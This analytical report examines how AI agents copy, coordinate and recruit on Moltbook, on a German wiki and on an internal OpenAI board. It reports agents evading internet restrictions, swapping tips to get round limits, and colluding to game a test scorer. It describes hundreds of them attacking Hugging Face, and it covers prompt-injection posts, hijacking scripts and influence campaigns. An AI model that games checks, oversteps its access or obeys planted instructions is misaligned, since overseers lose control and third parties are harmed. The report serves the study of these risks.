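Some of the disagreements come from what the researchers counted. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 85.6% of threads no comment got a reply. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia put the figure at 13.2%, but they looked only at threads with at least 25 comments. Zerhoudi's team included threads with a single comment, which can't contain a reply to another comment. The longer study also covers seven more months after Moltbook told agents to answer comments on their own posts first, which should have produced more replies.

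The samples also differ more than their dates suggest. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts over twelve days, while Zhang and colleagues collected nearly seven times as many over a shorter stretch of the same period. *The Moltbook Files* has 232,000 posts from the first twelve days. A study that continued for one more day, to 9 February, could take in another 356,389 token posts. A study can end up measuring mostly conversation or mostly scripts, depending on whether it includes that day and filters out the token posts. The spam filter that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia used removes posts with many repetitive comments, so it would miss a token post that nobody commented on.

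Edits to Moltbook's instruction files also make it harder to tell whether agents influence one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived snapshots and identified six changes. Strict limits immediately changed what agents did, while general advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step. Daily posts halved after Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat routine in March. A researcher who didn't know about the rewrite might have concluded that agents were learning from each other to post less.

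### Copying from the page

Agents copy text they can see. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies a public wiki that OpenAI's test agents used as a message board in June 2026. The record preserves what each agent wrote and what it could have seen beforehand.

The best evidence comes from words that the agents coined on the wiki. Some pages called the fourth round of a task "R4" and others called it "#4". The more often one form of a coined name appeared on a page, the more likely a newcomer was to use it, almost exactly in proportion. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time. A shared model hardly explains why agents wrote "R4" on one page and "#4" on another, though it might explain why they prefer capital letters. Across all the conventions that De Marzo and colleagues studied, they found 348 cases in which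 one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent use across the wiki. The agents followed the page in 72% of these cases. Some doubt remains because the record doesn't show what the agents read, and nobody assigned them to pages at random.

This kind of copying can also produce lopsided totals like the human-like ones on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that either opened a new page or picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on the same page. The agents had no preference for popular pages, but a few pages still attracted far more agents than the rest, in about the same pattern as on the real wiki. Each edit added another entry for its page to the list of recent edits, which made the next agent more likely to pick that page.

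These findings are compatible with the lack of influence that Li, Li and Zhou found. They looked for changes across an agent's next 20 posts, when the post it had commented on might no longer be in its context. On the wiki, the agents were writing on the page they copied from. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that what looks like social learning on Moltbook may be "short-horizon contextual conditioning", in which an agent picks up whatever is in its context but has no lasting social memory.

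Laboratory experiments can show cause more clearly because the researchers control what the agent sees. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), researchers paired two agents, chose the answer that one appeared to give, and recorded how often the other changed its answer. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that language-model agents copied more than human participants, but not very sensibly. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it performed was 0.25, compared with 0.87–0.90 for two conventional search algorithms.

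None of the Moltbook studies described here controlled what agents read, so a simple experiment would help. On a human site, Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen contributions a single upvote, which made further upvotes 32% more likely, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Researchers could repeat this on Moltbook and check whether the agents that received the extra upvotes changed what they posted next.

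### Persuasion and instructions

If agents rarely carry what they read from one visit to the next, an agent that preaches a religion on Moltbook will struggle to convert anyone by argument. Other agents may reply warmly and then write about something else the next time they post. This also casts doubt on a warning from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia that misinformation could persist indefinitely on Moltbook and reach every agent through the best-connected ones. They based the warning on a model of epidemics, in which those who catch something pass it on, but they didn't measure how often agents pass on what they read.

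A post containing a command can do harm as soon as an agent runs it, even if the post has no lasting influence on what the agent writes. A few obedient agents can be enough. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of responses to attack posts as compliant, 7.5% as defensive, and 17.0% as treating the attack as a philosophical question. These figures don't show how many agents obeyed, because an agent can reply compliantly without doing what the post asked, or obey without replying.

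Text that an agent reads can keep influencing it after the visit if the agent saves the text to its memory file. A shared page can have a lasting influence on a whole group. The agents on the wiki each worked for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but their pages stayed up for days, so the first agents to write set the conventions for agents that arrived after they had left.

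## Coordination among agents

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's. Acting alike isn't enough, and neither is influence, because an agent can pick up a phrase from a page without fitting its plans to anyone else's. People use the word "coordination" much more loosely, for four different situations.

| Case | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
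| Common cause | Agents do the same thing because they share a model, an instruction file or a piece of news | Similar agents do it even when they can't see the others |
| One operator | One person or organisation decides what many accounts do | The accounts share a server, a payer, instruction files or a registration date |
| Shared traces | Agents use what others have left in a place they all visit | Visitors reuse something found only there, such as an odd name or a mistake, and other agents don't |
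| Messages | Agents write to one another, agree on a plan and divide the work | Requests get replies, and agents then do the jobs that others gave them |

Under the strict definition, agents coordinate with one another only through messages or shared traces. When one operator directs a thousand accounts, the operator does the coordinating, and the agents don't need to know about each other. Shared traces are a borderline case. An agent that uses an answer another agent left on a page is adjusting to that agent, much as an ant follows a scent trail, but the two may never exchange messages.

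### One burst of posts, four explanations

Suppose 200 accounts on a forum for agents post the same sentence, "Back up your memory file tonight", within half an hour. If the forum has just added that sentence to the routine its agents fetch, the shared routine is the simplest explanation. Agents that check in every half hour would be spread more or less evenly over that period, so about seven copies would appear each minute until all 200 had checked in. A researcher could test this explanation by running a new agent with the same model and routine but hiding all other posts from it. If the new agent still posts the sentence, it didn't need to see the other accounts' posts to do so.

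One operator could produce the same burst with a short script. The copies might arrive within seconds, but a careful operator would spread them over the half hour to look natural, so even spacing doesn't rule out a script. The forum's records would be more useful than the posts, because they might show that somebody registered all 200 accounts in one afternoon and ran them from a single server.

If the agents were copying from one another, the burst would probably start slowly and speed up as copies filled the list of newest posts. Agents that visited before the first copy appeared wouldn't have posted it. A moderator could test this by deleting the early copies. Copying should then decrease, whereas a script or a line in the routine would keep producing posts.

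Identical posts are poor evidence of coordination among agents, even though they are the easiest thing to notice. Moltbook's floods of token posts, for example, required no agreement between agents. The least likely explanation for identical posts is that the agents agreed by message, since agents that divide up work have little reason to post the same thing 200 times. One agent might write the text while others look for suitable communities or answer questions, and the evidence of this would be the requests and replies they exchanged beforehand.

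### Influence campaigns run by agents

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns on social media with very little human involvement. US officials and security researchers told the paper that the operators used freely available Chinese models to run hundreds of agents, according to The Indian Express' version of the article, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. In most cases, the officials said, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. The agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics and current events.

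The Iranian campaign targeted Americans with accounts that posed as ordinary residents of major US cities, shared popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts in the first half of the year. Officials said less about the Chinese campaign, which experimented with the same basic approach, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026).

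US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers investigated the campaigns and concluded that states were behind the Iranian and Chinese ones and private companies were behind two Israeli ones. For the claims about the two governments, the public has to rely on mostly anonymous sources. They may well be right, since platforms and intelligence agencies can see server addresses and registration records, but outside researchers can't see those records to check the attribution. The follower count also doesn't show how many followers were real or changed their minds about anything.

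The evidence is better for one of the Israeli campaigns because the company behind it, IntelEye, admitted running the accounts. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware company NSO. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and let agents run about 1,000 of them, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and joined arguments about Israel's coming election, with some accounts supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Sellek said the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement.

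Sellek described this as defensive research into how people might misuse poorly protected models, and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He admitted that the company should have told the platforms. Meta called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms and said its automated systems had removed most of them. Strangers argued with the accounts, which supported both sides of an election. Supporting both sides fits an experiment better than a campaign for a candidate, but it would also suit a client who only wanted more arguments.

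These are cases of one operator steering many accounts. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) says that the agents also coordinated the accounts' messages and interactions, which would make them unusual. With scripted bots, a person had to plan who would say what. If agents can do this among themselves, an operator can give a thousand accounts one goal and leave the planning to them. The published reports don't establish that the agents did this. Agents with the same instructions would take up the same themes even without reading one another's posts, and IntelEye's agents took opposite sides, which doesn't suggest a shared plan.

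Agents help an operator a lot even when they don't plan together. Each account can word its posts differently and answer whoever replies, so a platform that searches for repeated text will find less of it. The advantage is not yet decisive, since Meta caught most of IntelEye's accounts and officials described the campaigns as relatively crude. The choice of model also matters, because a company such as OpenAI can cut off a customer who runs fake accounts through its service, but nobody can cut off an operator who runs a downloaded open model on private machines.

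### The German wiki

DSE wiki, where De Marzo and colleagues traced the spread of "R4" and "#4", provides a much fuller record, and in this case no operator wanted the agents to coordinate. The German-language site for programmers was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the past decade. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and three colleagues announced in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki.

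The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). That averages fewer than five posts per name. The number of agents may be different, because one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared one.

As far as the researchers could reconstruct, OpenAI had given the agents a timed test of looking things up on the web, usually with five questions. In one example, the agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds in which it could search and experiment but didn't know the next question. The agents had very little time for the later questions, sometimes only 65 seconds, according to the second copy of collusion.wiki's report. Many questions were about obscure American statistics, such as construction wages or the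 cancer rate in Iowa.

Under that kind of time pressure, a page of ready answers is very useful, because an agent may not be able to find a figure in a public database in 65 seconds but can copy one from a wiki in two or three. Nobody had told the agents to share anything, and they were supposed to read the web without writing to it. Here and in the later attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the agents got around limits on their internet access.

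The activity grew in two stages. An agent first tried to edit a different public wiki on 11 May, and the first successful edit to DSE wiki followed on 24 May. For about three weeks, the agents mostly left lists of links that were useful for their tasks. They were coordinating through shared traces, since a later agent could use a list that nobody had addressed to it. On 16 June activity jumped, and the agents began writing to one another directly to ask for answers, pool their results and exchange tips for getting round their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted such a tip, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

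That reply is better evidence of coordination than any number of similar pages. Two copies of the same model might independently write a list of links about construction wages, but an agent that reports on someone else's tip must have read the tip. The second agent's report may still have been inaccurate.

By then, the wiki's administrator was deleting the pages as spam. At the peak, the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created roughly 400, according to Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. On 19 June an agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and pointed the others to a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". It wrote that the "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically", according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters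 report that broke the story. The agents also replaced the site's front page with their own links, and some impersonated its moderators.

Addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped abruptly the next day, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited. The agents returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and intervened. The timing fits, but the test could also have been due to finish, and OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the wiki.

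The researchers could see what the agents had written on the wiki but not the reasoning that the models produced beforehand, which only OpenAI holds. They also didn't know whether the task was part of training or testing. The wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters. A short reply such as "thanks, that worked" would have disappeared with the page, so the record may understate how much the agents talked to one another.

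The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the names referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but an agent can call itself anything. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's Azure servers. OpenAI sometimes uses those servers, but so do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's addresses were stronger evidence.

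Before publication, OpenAI said that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen, and denied a claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The next day it acknowledged "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints. It said it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and as similar to cases it had already made public. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

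This explains why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki, but not why the wiki's administrator had to clean up without hearing from the company. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Two of the reports involved agents passing messages or files to one another, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI svela 6 casi di agenti AI fuori dalle regole*. In one, models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store. In the other, agents that were meant to work together couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded their work to public hosting services, despite an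 instruction to keep it in local storage. OpenAI presents the six cases as extreme examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

### More sites

Once the wiki's contents were public, other people could search the web for the same traces. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that five days later Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, all of whom had found more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18. Von Arx's group counted 23 and warned that every estimate was incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported 12, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more.

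Most of the lists shared a core of public wikis, text-storage sites, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. The more unusual entries included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers.

The investigators mostly looked for strings of text that also appeared on the German wiki, the same or similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions. In some cases, they also traced the activity to Azure servers. A made-up username that appears in two places in the same week probably links the activity in both places to the same group of agents. A query about cancer in Iowa is weaker evidence of coordination, because any agent working on that question might write it, even if it had never encountered the wiki.

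Many of the six sets of investigators started from the same wiki and searched for matches to it, so their findings are weaker confirmation than six independent investigations would be. They may share the same mistakes about what counts as an agent's trace. This method will also miss any agents that used different names and worked on different questions. Reuters couldn't verify each claim individually, so "more than ten" is a sensible figure to use, though the true number could be much higher.

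OpenAI didn't answer Reuters' questions about the number of sites. It said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company hadn't contacted him.

### The board behind the Hugging Face attack

In a separate case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a message board inside OpenAI's systems. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

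These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Unlike the wiki researchers, they had about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, so their paper is by far the better source on why agents coordinated.

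One agent's task turned out to be impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended, and the board began when that agent asked whether others could help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. Some agents with the same task formed teams. Soon the main subject was how to make ExploitGym's automatic scorer pass an agent that hadn't solved its task, which would help any agent whose task was impossible.

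The clearest evidence of coordination is the division of work. One agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], took over the research of the agent that had started the board and sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, but even half that share would be a lot for agents that weren't supposed to know about one another.

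The agents also had rules to avoid interfering with one another. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and marked who owned a piece of work. The Indian Express reprints one message that begins "please_HOLD_swarm", which OpenAI translated as a request that everyone pause while the sender prepared a way to copy data out. Such a message makes sense only if the sender expected others to change what they were doing, so a common cause can't explain it. The rules didn't always work, and some groups of agents came into conflict.

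The same article also describes an online chatroom for 14 agents whose owners were having dinner together in New York. The agents introduced themselves, offered favours and debated email standards. One owner said afterwards that they "didn't achieve anything". The agents exchanged plenty of messages but had no work to divide, so they hardly coordinated by the strict definition.

On the July board, the attack grew out of the efforts to trick the scorer. The agents thought records from other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and another repeated it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Their written reasoning shows they recognised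 that the attack was outside their task.

It is hard to say how much coordination helped the agents. They did some things that probably no single agent could have, such as experiments that needed one agent to submit its work while others watched what happened. But they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation, and they spent much of their effort on a problem that didn't exist.

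Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. They didn't use the codes, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the codes would have worked. Agents also used the board to warn newcomers not to look at the codes, which spread the mistake.

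The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators agreed with the company to cover only seven questions. They had six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Wijk and colleagues largely acknowledge this, and say that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of their editing decisions. The totals for agents and messages are probably close because they are based on a large record of the board, but the percentages that depend on an AI classifier are less reliable.

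OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the habit further back, to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes of this kind and adding their own. The notes gradually became a message board, though nobody had set out to build one. As on the German wiki, the agents left traces before they began holding conversations.

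OpenAI also says that the agents which started the July board had been trained while the earlier one was in use. They may therefore have picked up a habit of looking for other agents in training. This common cause would help explain why so many agents, each running separately, started using the board at once. Closing one board would then do little to prevent another, because every copy of the model would have the same habit. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using such a board on 27 June and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

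### Shared purpose or separate rewards

Von Arx and her colleagues say that the agents on the wiki colluded, which they define as cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way that the developers didn't intend. By that definition, the agents on both the wiki and the July board clearly colluded. But the word also suggests a group with a purpose of its own. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Reuters that the messages resembled "some sort of underground network". Leitner, the wiki host, thought it was wrong to blame the AI because it was only doing what it had been created to do.

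In Leitner's view, each agent was pursuing a result on its own task and used other agents as it would use a search engine. OpenAI similarly calls the agents' actions in the July attack a byproduct of trying to solve the test. That motive explains why an agent would read the wiki or request an answer there. It explains less well why an agent would post an answer it had already found, since posting doesn't improve its own score.

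There are fairly ordinary explanations, however. An agent that posted its answer to the first question usually had four more questions to answer, so it could expect help in return. It may also have copied what it saw others doing on the page, as De Marzo and colleagues found with names. And companies train their models to be helpful, so the models may well help whoever asks on a wiki. The agents rarely described themselves as a group. Ars Technica reports that they used the word "swarm" in three of 18,000 posts.

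The agents' behavior on the July board is harder to explain by their separate rewards. Some agreed to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the "collective" could learn about the scorer. A few crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

One recruiter's message suggests that the agents had mixed motives. The recruiter told an agent that it was already "POISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". "Poisoned" was the agents' word for having seen one of the secret codes, which they thought would disqualify them. The recruiter was arguing that the agent had nothing to lose and also appealing to the good of the group. Using both arguments made sense only if agents cared about their own scores as well as the group.

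The transcripts also suggest that agents acted both out of self-interest and to help each other. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. Others wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access to shared tools and passwords. But the full report also describes a general inclination to help their "peers". The agents' written reasons may not be the real ones, and an AI did much of the sorting of those reasons, but separate rewards alone don't explain that inclination.

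The agents probably coordinated because they wanted to pass their tests, were inclined to help agents like themselves, and nearly all shared a goal, since so many had impossible tasks. The major projects on the board all served that goal. None of the evidence points to an aim that would have outlasted the test, such as keeping the group alive for its own sake. The agents on the wiki did protect their pages from deletion, but the pages held answers they were still using.

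An experiment could distinguish between the two readings better than more transcripts could. Researchers could give some agents an easy task and see whether they keep working for the others after finishing it, when they have nothing left to gain. They could also give two groups conflicting tasks, so that one agent's success would mean another's failure. Agents with a shared purpose should keep cooperating, while agents that are only trying to pass should start to withhold answers or post false ones. The July investigation couldn't address this because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and what the agents might have done in other circumstances.

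## How agents recruit other agents and people

An agent recruits another agent or a person when it makes an offer the target could refuse, and the offer leads the target to join a group, adopt the agent's instructions or spread its message. On the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, agents recruited one another openly and gave reasons why a particular agent should volunteer. On public platforms, it is usually harder to tell who made the offer and whether the target was free to refuse.

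Suppose an agent called Wren runs a group that swaps notes on repairing spreadsheets. Wren could post "All welcome", an open invitation that recruits nobody until somebody accepts it. Wren could also reply to an agent that has complained about a broken spreadsheet, describe the group and ask it to join. If the agent agrees, Wren has recruited it. But if the agent's operator reads about the group and tells the agent to sign up, the operator has made the decision and enrolled the agent. Wren could also post an instruction to join, disguised as a message from the agent's own software. An agent that obeys has joined through prompt injection, without considering the offer.

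An agent can weigh an offer without having an inner life. A researcher could test whether an agent is weighing an offer by changing the terms. If it joins a group that shares spreadsheet tips but turns down one that wants its passwords, its answer depends on the terms. An agent that mistakes a planted line of text for an order would probably join either group.

### The Church of Molt

The best-known group on Moltbook is the Church of Molt, whose faith is Crustafarianism. An agent called Memeothy founded it in the site's first days, with five tenets (one is "Memory is Sacred"), a website and a scripture that its prophets add verses to. By the next morning it had 64 prophets, according to *OpenClaw Moltbook and the AI Agents*.

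Astral Codex Ten describes the church's 64 prophets as the first 64 AIs to join, so 64 appears to be the number of prophet seats rather than the total membership. The seats seem to have filled quickly, but the church could have ended up with 64 members or several thousand. Some of the 64 may also have shared an operator.

Visitors to the church's website reported that an agent became a prophet by running a script that rewrote its configuration files, including SOUL.md, to contain the church's tenets and declare the agent a member of the congregation. The site told operators to send their agents there to run the script. Operators who did this enrolled their agents themselves, whereas an agent that came across the church on Moltbook and ran the script without being asked was recruited. The 64 prophets probably include both kinds, in unknown proportions.

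Because of the script, the religion could also outlast a single visit to the site. SOUL.md loads with every session, so a convert would start each one as a Crustafarian. In this respect, joining the church works like a successful prompt injection, except that the agent had a chance to read what it was agreeing to.

*When Agents Talk* describes a post that offered agents citizenship in an agent government after a three-minute setup. According to 10a Labs, the software behind the offer stole access keys and added the agent's machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An agent willing to run a stranger's script to join a church has little protection against an offer like this.

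The evidence that the church was an agent's idea is mostly the word of its operator, who goes by rk. According to Astral Codex Ten, he said his agent started the religion "while I slept". Platformer also credits one person's agent with both the religion and the website. This is possible, since an agent can register a web address and publish a site if its operator has given it a way to pay. But rk also said he was monitoring the church closely, so he could have stepped in later even if he slept through the founding. Astral Codex Ten suspected that somebody had, because agents on Moltbook founded religions all the time and almost all of them died out within hours. The agent probably wrote most of the text, but rk gave it the means to set up the church and may have kept the church going.

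David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, found that a psalm one bot contributed to the church contained hostile commands meant to take over the church's web pages and rewrite its scripture, according to Tangermann's *Bots on Moltbook Are Selling Each Prompt Injection “Drugs” to Get “High”*.

### Invitations, a messaging app and "drugs"

Emergence, a rival faith, sought converts more actively. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent called TokhyAgent that commented on hundreds of posts, asking each poster to join. The comments were spam, but they were also attempted recruitment because they addressed particular agents, unlike a website open to any visitor. There is no count of how many agents agreed, and outsiders don't know whether TokhyAgent's operator told it to evangelise.

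Another agent, eudaemon_0, one of the most respected accounts on Moltbook, campaigned for encrypted messaging that would let agents talk without people watching. This alarmed a number of human readers. The app it preferred, Claude Connect, was made by its own operator. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the campaign reflected an agent's excessive loyalty, perhaps with some direct human puppeteering. The operator therefore determined what eudaemon_0 promoted, even if the agent chose the words and the audience.

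Claude Connect may have gained at least one user. AI-Noon, an agent whose operator uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, comments on Moltbook in the style of a Muslim jurist. After what eudaemon_0 called a "private conversation" with AI-Noon, eudaemon_0 began repeatedly mentioning *ikhlas*, an Islamic term for sincerity, in its posts. Nobody else saw the conversation, but Astral Codex Ten guesses that the two talked through Claude Connect and that the app kept the messages in eudaemon_0's prompt permanently. If so, recruiting AI-Noon changed eudaemon_0 more than it changed AI-Noon.

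An agent named ClaudeAlliance called on other agents to strike on 1 March by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, to pressure the companies that sell access to models. By 2 February, two other agents had offered to join. An agent loses nothing by promising to strike a month ahead, and in most setups the operator chooses the model, so the strike would have needed the operators' help.

The trade in "digital drugs" comes closest to prompt injection. The drugs were prompts that supposedly changed how an agent perceived its own context. One agent on Moltbook reported that old logs and new messages had become "equally vivid". An agent that knowingly loads such a prompt has accepted an offer, although Tangermann calls the drugs prompt injections. The prompt becomes an injection if it also does something the buyer didn't agree to, and Reid warns that these prompts could be used to steal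 passwords or access keys.

The agent with the vivid logs wrote that its "human set up a 'drug store'" for it. If the post is true, an operator both ran the shop and provided its customer. Another post claimed that "the underground is THRIVING", but neither Tangermann nor the posts he quotes give sales figures. A language model that has read about drug forums can write that claim even if no underground exists.

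### Instructions inside ordinary posts

Most posts that try to get agents to do something don't mention a group. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, tried to measure how common such calls to action are, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They listed words and phrases that tend to prompt action, such as "run", "execute", "must" and "how to", and flagged the 7,173 posts (18.4%) that contained at least one.

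The share of flagged posts doesn't measure risk, though it is often taken to. The word list would flag a recipe or the sentence "you should all be proud of yourselves". It also includes "do" and "use", which appear in most English texts of any length, so it is odd that more than four in five posts contained none of the words. Either many posts were very short or the matching was stricter than the description suggests.

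Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keyword. They counted words such as "unsafe" or "risky" as warnings and phrases such as "good idea" as endorsements. Endorsements were more common than warnings overall, but warnings made up a larger share of the comments on flagged posts than on other posts. They read this as a sign that agents police one another without a moderator. But they give no percentages for this difference in their text and describe no statistical test in their methods section.

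The warnings may also reflect how much agents on Moltbook wrote about security. A post that advises others to check a skill before installing it would be flagged for giving advice, and a reply that agrees ("yes, unknown skills are risky") would be counted as a warning against the post. Someone would have to read the posts alongside their replies to find out whether agents really object to bad instructions. The data also contain only one comment for every seven posts, so most instructions, good or bad, received no recorded reply.

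*When Agents Talk* gives a similar but unrelated figure. It classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, this time using a language model to judge their content. About 70% of the harmful posts were "manipulative", a category that includes flattery, demands for obedience and attempts to set agents against people, and so roughly matches pushy recruitment. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too many posts. Openly malicious posts were much rarer, at 3,378, or 1.48% of the total.

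The study also documents two campaigns on 31 January from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. One campaign repeated an open invitation to trade upvotes, along with the slogan "No more humans", in 5,295 posts. Of these, 4,999 appeared within a single minute.

The other campaign planted instructions for agents to upvote and follow, disguised as a system message, in 1,884 posts that looked like cheerful greetings from a newcomer. The two accounts published these posts in bursts over about three and a half hours. At Moltbook's current public limit of one post every 30 minutes per account, the same number would have taken them almost 20 days.

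10a Labs didn't measure whether any agent obeyed the instructions planted in the greeting campaign's posts. The campaign is evidence only that, for an afternoon, an agent reading the newest posts was quite likely to encounter them. It doesn't show recruitment, because the text was built so that agents would comply without weighing whether to, and there is no record that it gained any followers.

### When recruitment spreads by itself

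A recruiter can win a few members by working hard. A group grows without its founder only if the recruits recruit. Whether they do so fast enough comes down to a simple product:

*new recruits per recruit = agents reached × share that adopt the message and pass it on*

A group keeps growing if each recruit brings in more than one other on average. Below that rate, each round of recruits is smaller than the last and growth eventually stops. Epidemiologists use the same condition to tell whether an infection will spread.

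Suppose, with invented numbers, that each active member of Wren's group tells 60 other agents about it before it stops recruiting. Of those, 4% join, and half of the new members go on to tell others. Each active member therefore brings in an average of 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 active recruits. Ten founding members would bring in 12, who would bring in about 14 more. After ten rounds there would have been about 320 founders and active recruits in total, and the group would still be growing.

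It doesn't take much to stop this:

| Invented situation | Agents reached | Share that adopt and pass it on | New recruits per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| A rate limit cuts each member's reach to 20 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Operators must approve, and half say no | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| The model refuses a quarter of the offers it would have accepted | 60 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| All of these together | 20 | 0.75% | 0.15 |

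At 0.9, the group would level off at about 100 active members, including the ten founders. With all the obstacles together, it would level off at about 12, meaning the founders would have recruited about two others.

Rate limits are less reliable than they look in the table. The formula counts everyone a member reaches before that member stops recruiting, however long that takes, so a limit of 20 comments a day only slows down an agent that keeps going for three days. The limit works on Moltbook mainly because so many accounts stop posting soon after they join.

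Model refusals have a different weakness because agents running on the same model tend to accept or refuse the same offers. An offer that gets past the model may therefore succeed with nearly all of its agents, even if there are thousands. An average refusal rate of 25% could mean that every agent refuses sometimes, or that one model in four always refuses and the rest never do. In the second case, the group can still spread among agents running on the other models.

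*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found a sparse network on Moltbook in which a few hub accounts received a large part of the interaction. In such a network, a recruitment message will probably stop spreading if it persuades only ordinary accounts, but it could spread widely if it persuades a hub early on.

Fast early growth doesn't prove that the condition holds. If Memeothy reached 10,000 agents and 1% of them became members, the Church of Molt would have had 100 members even if no prophet recruited anyone. Press coverage would also have helped. To show that the church spread from agent to agent, someone would need a record of who invited whom, not just the number of prophets.

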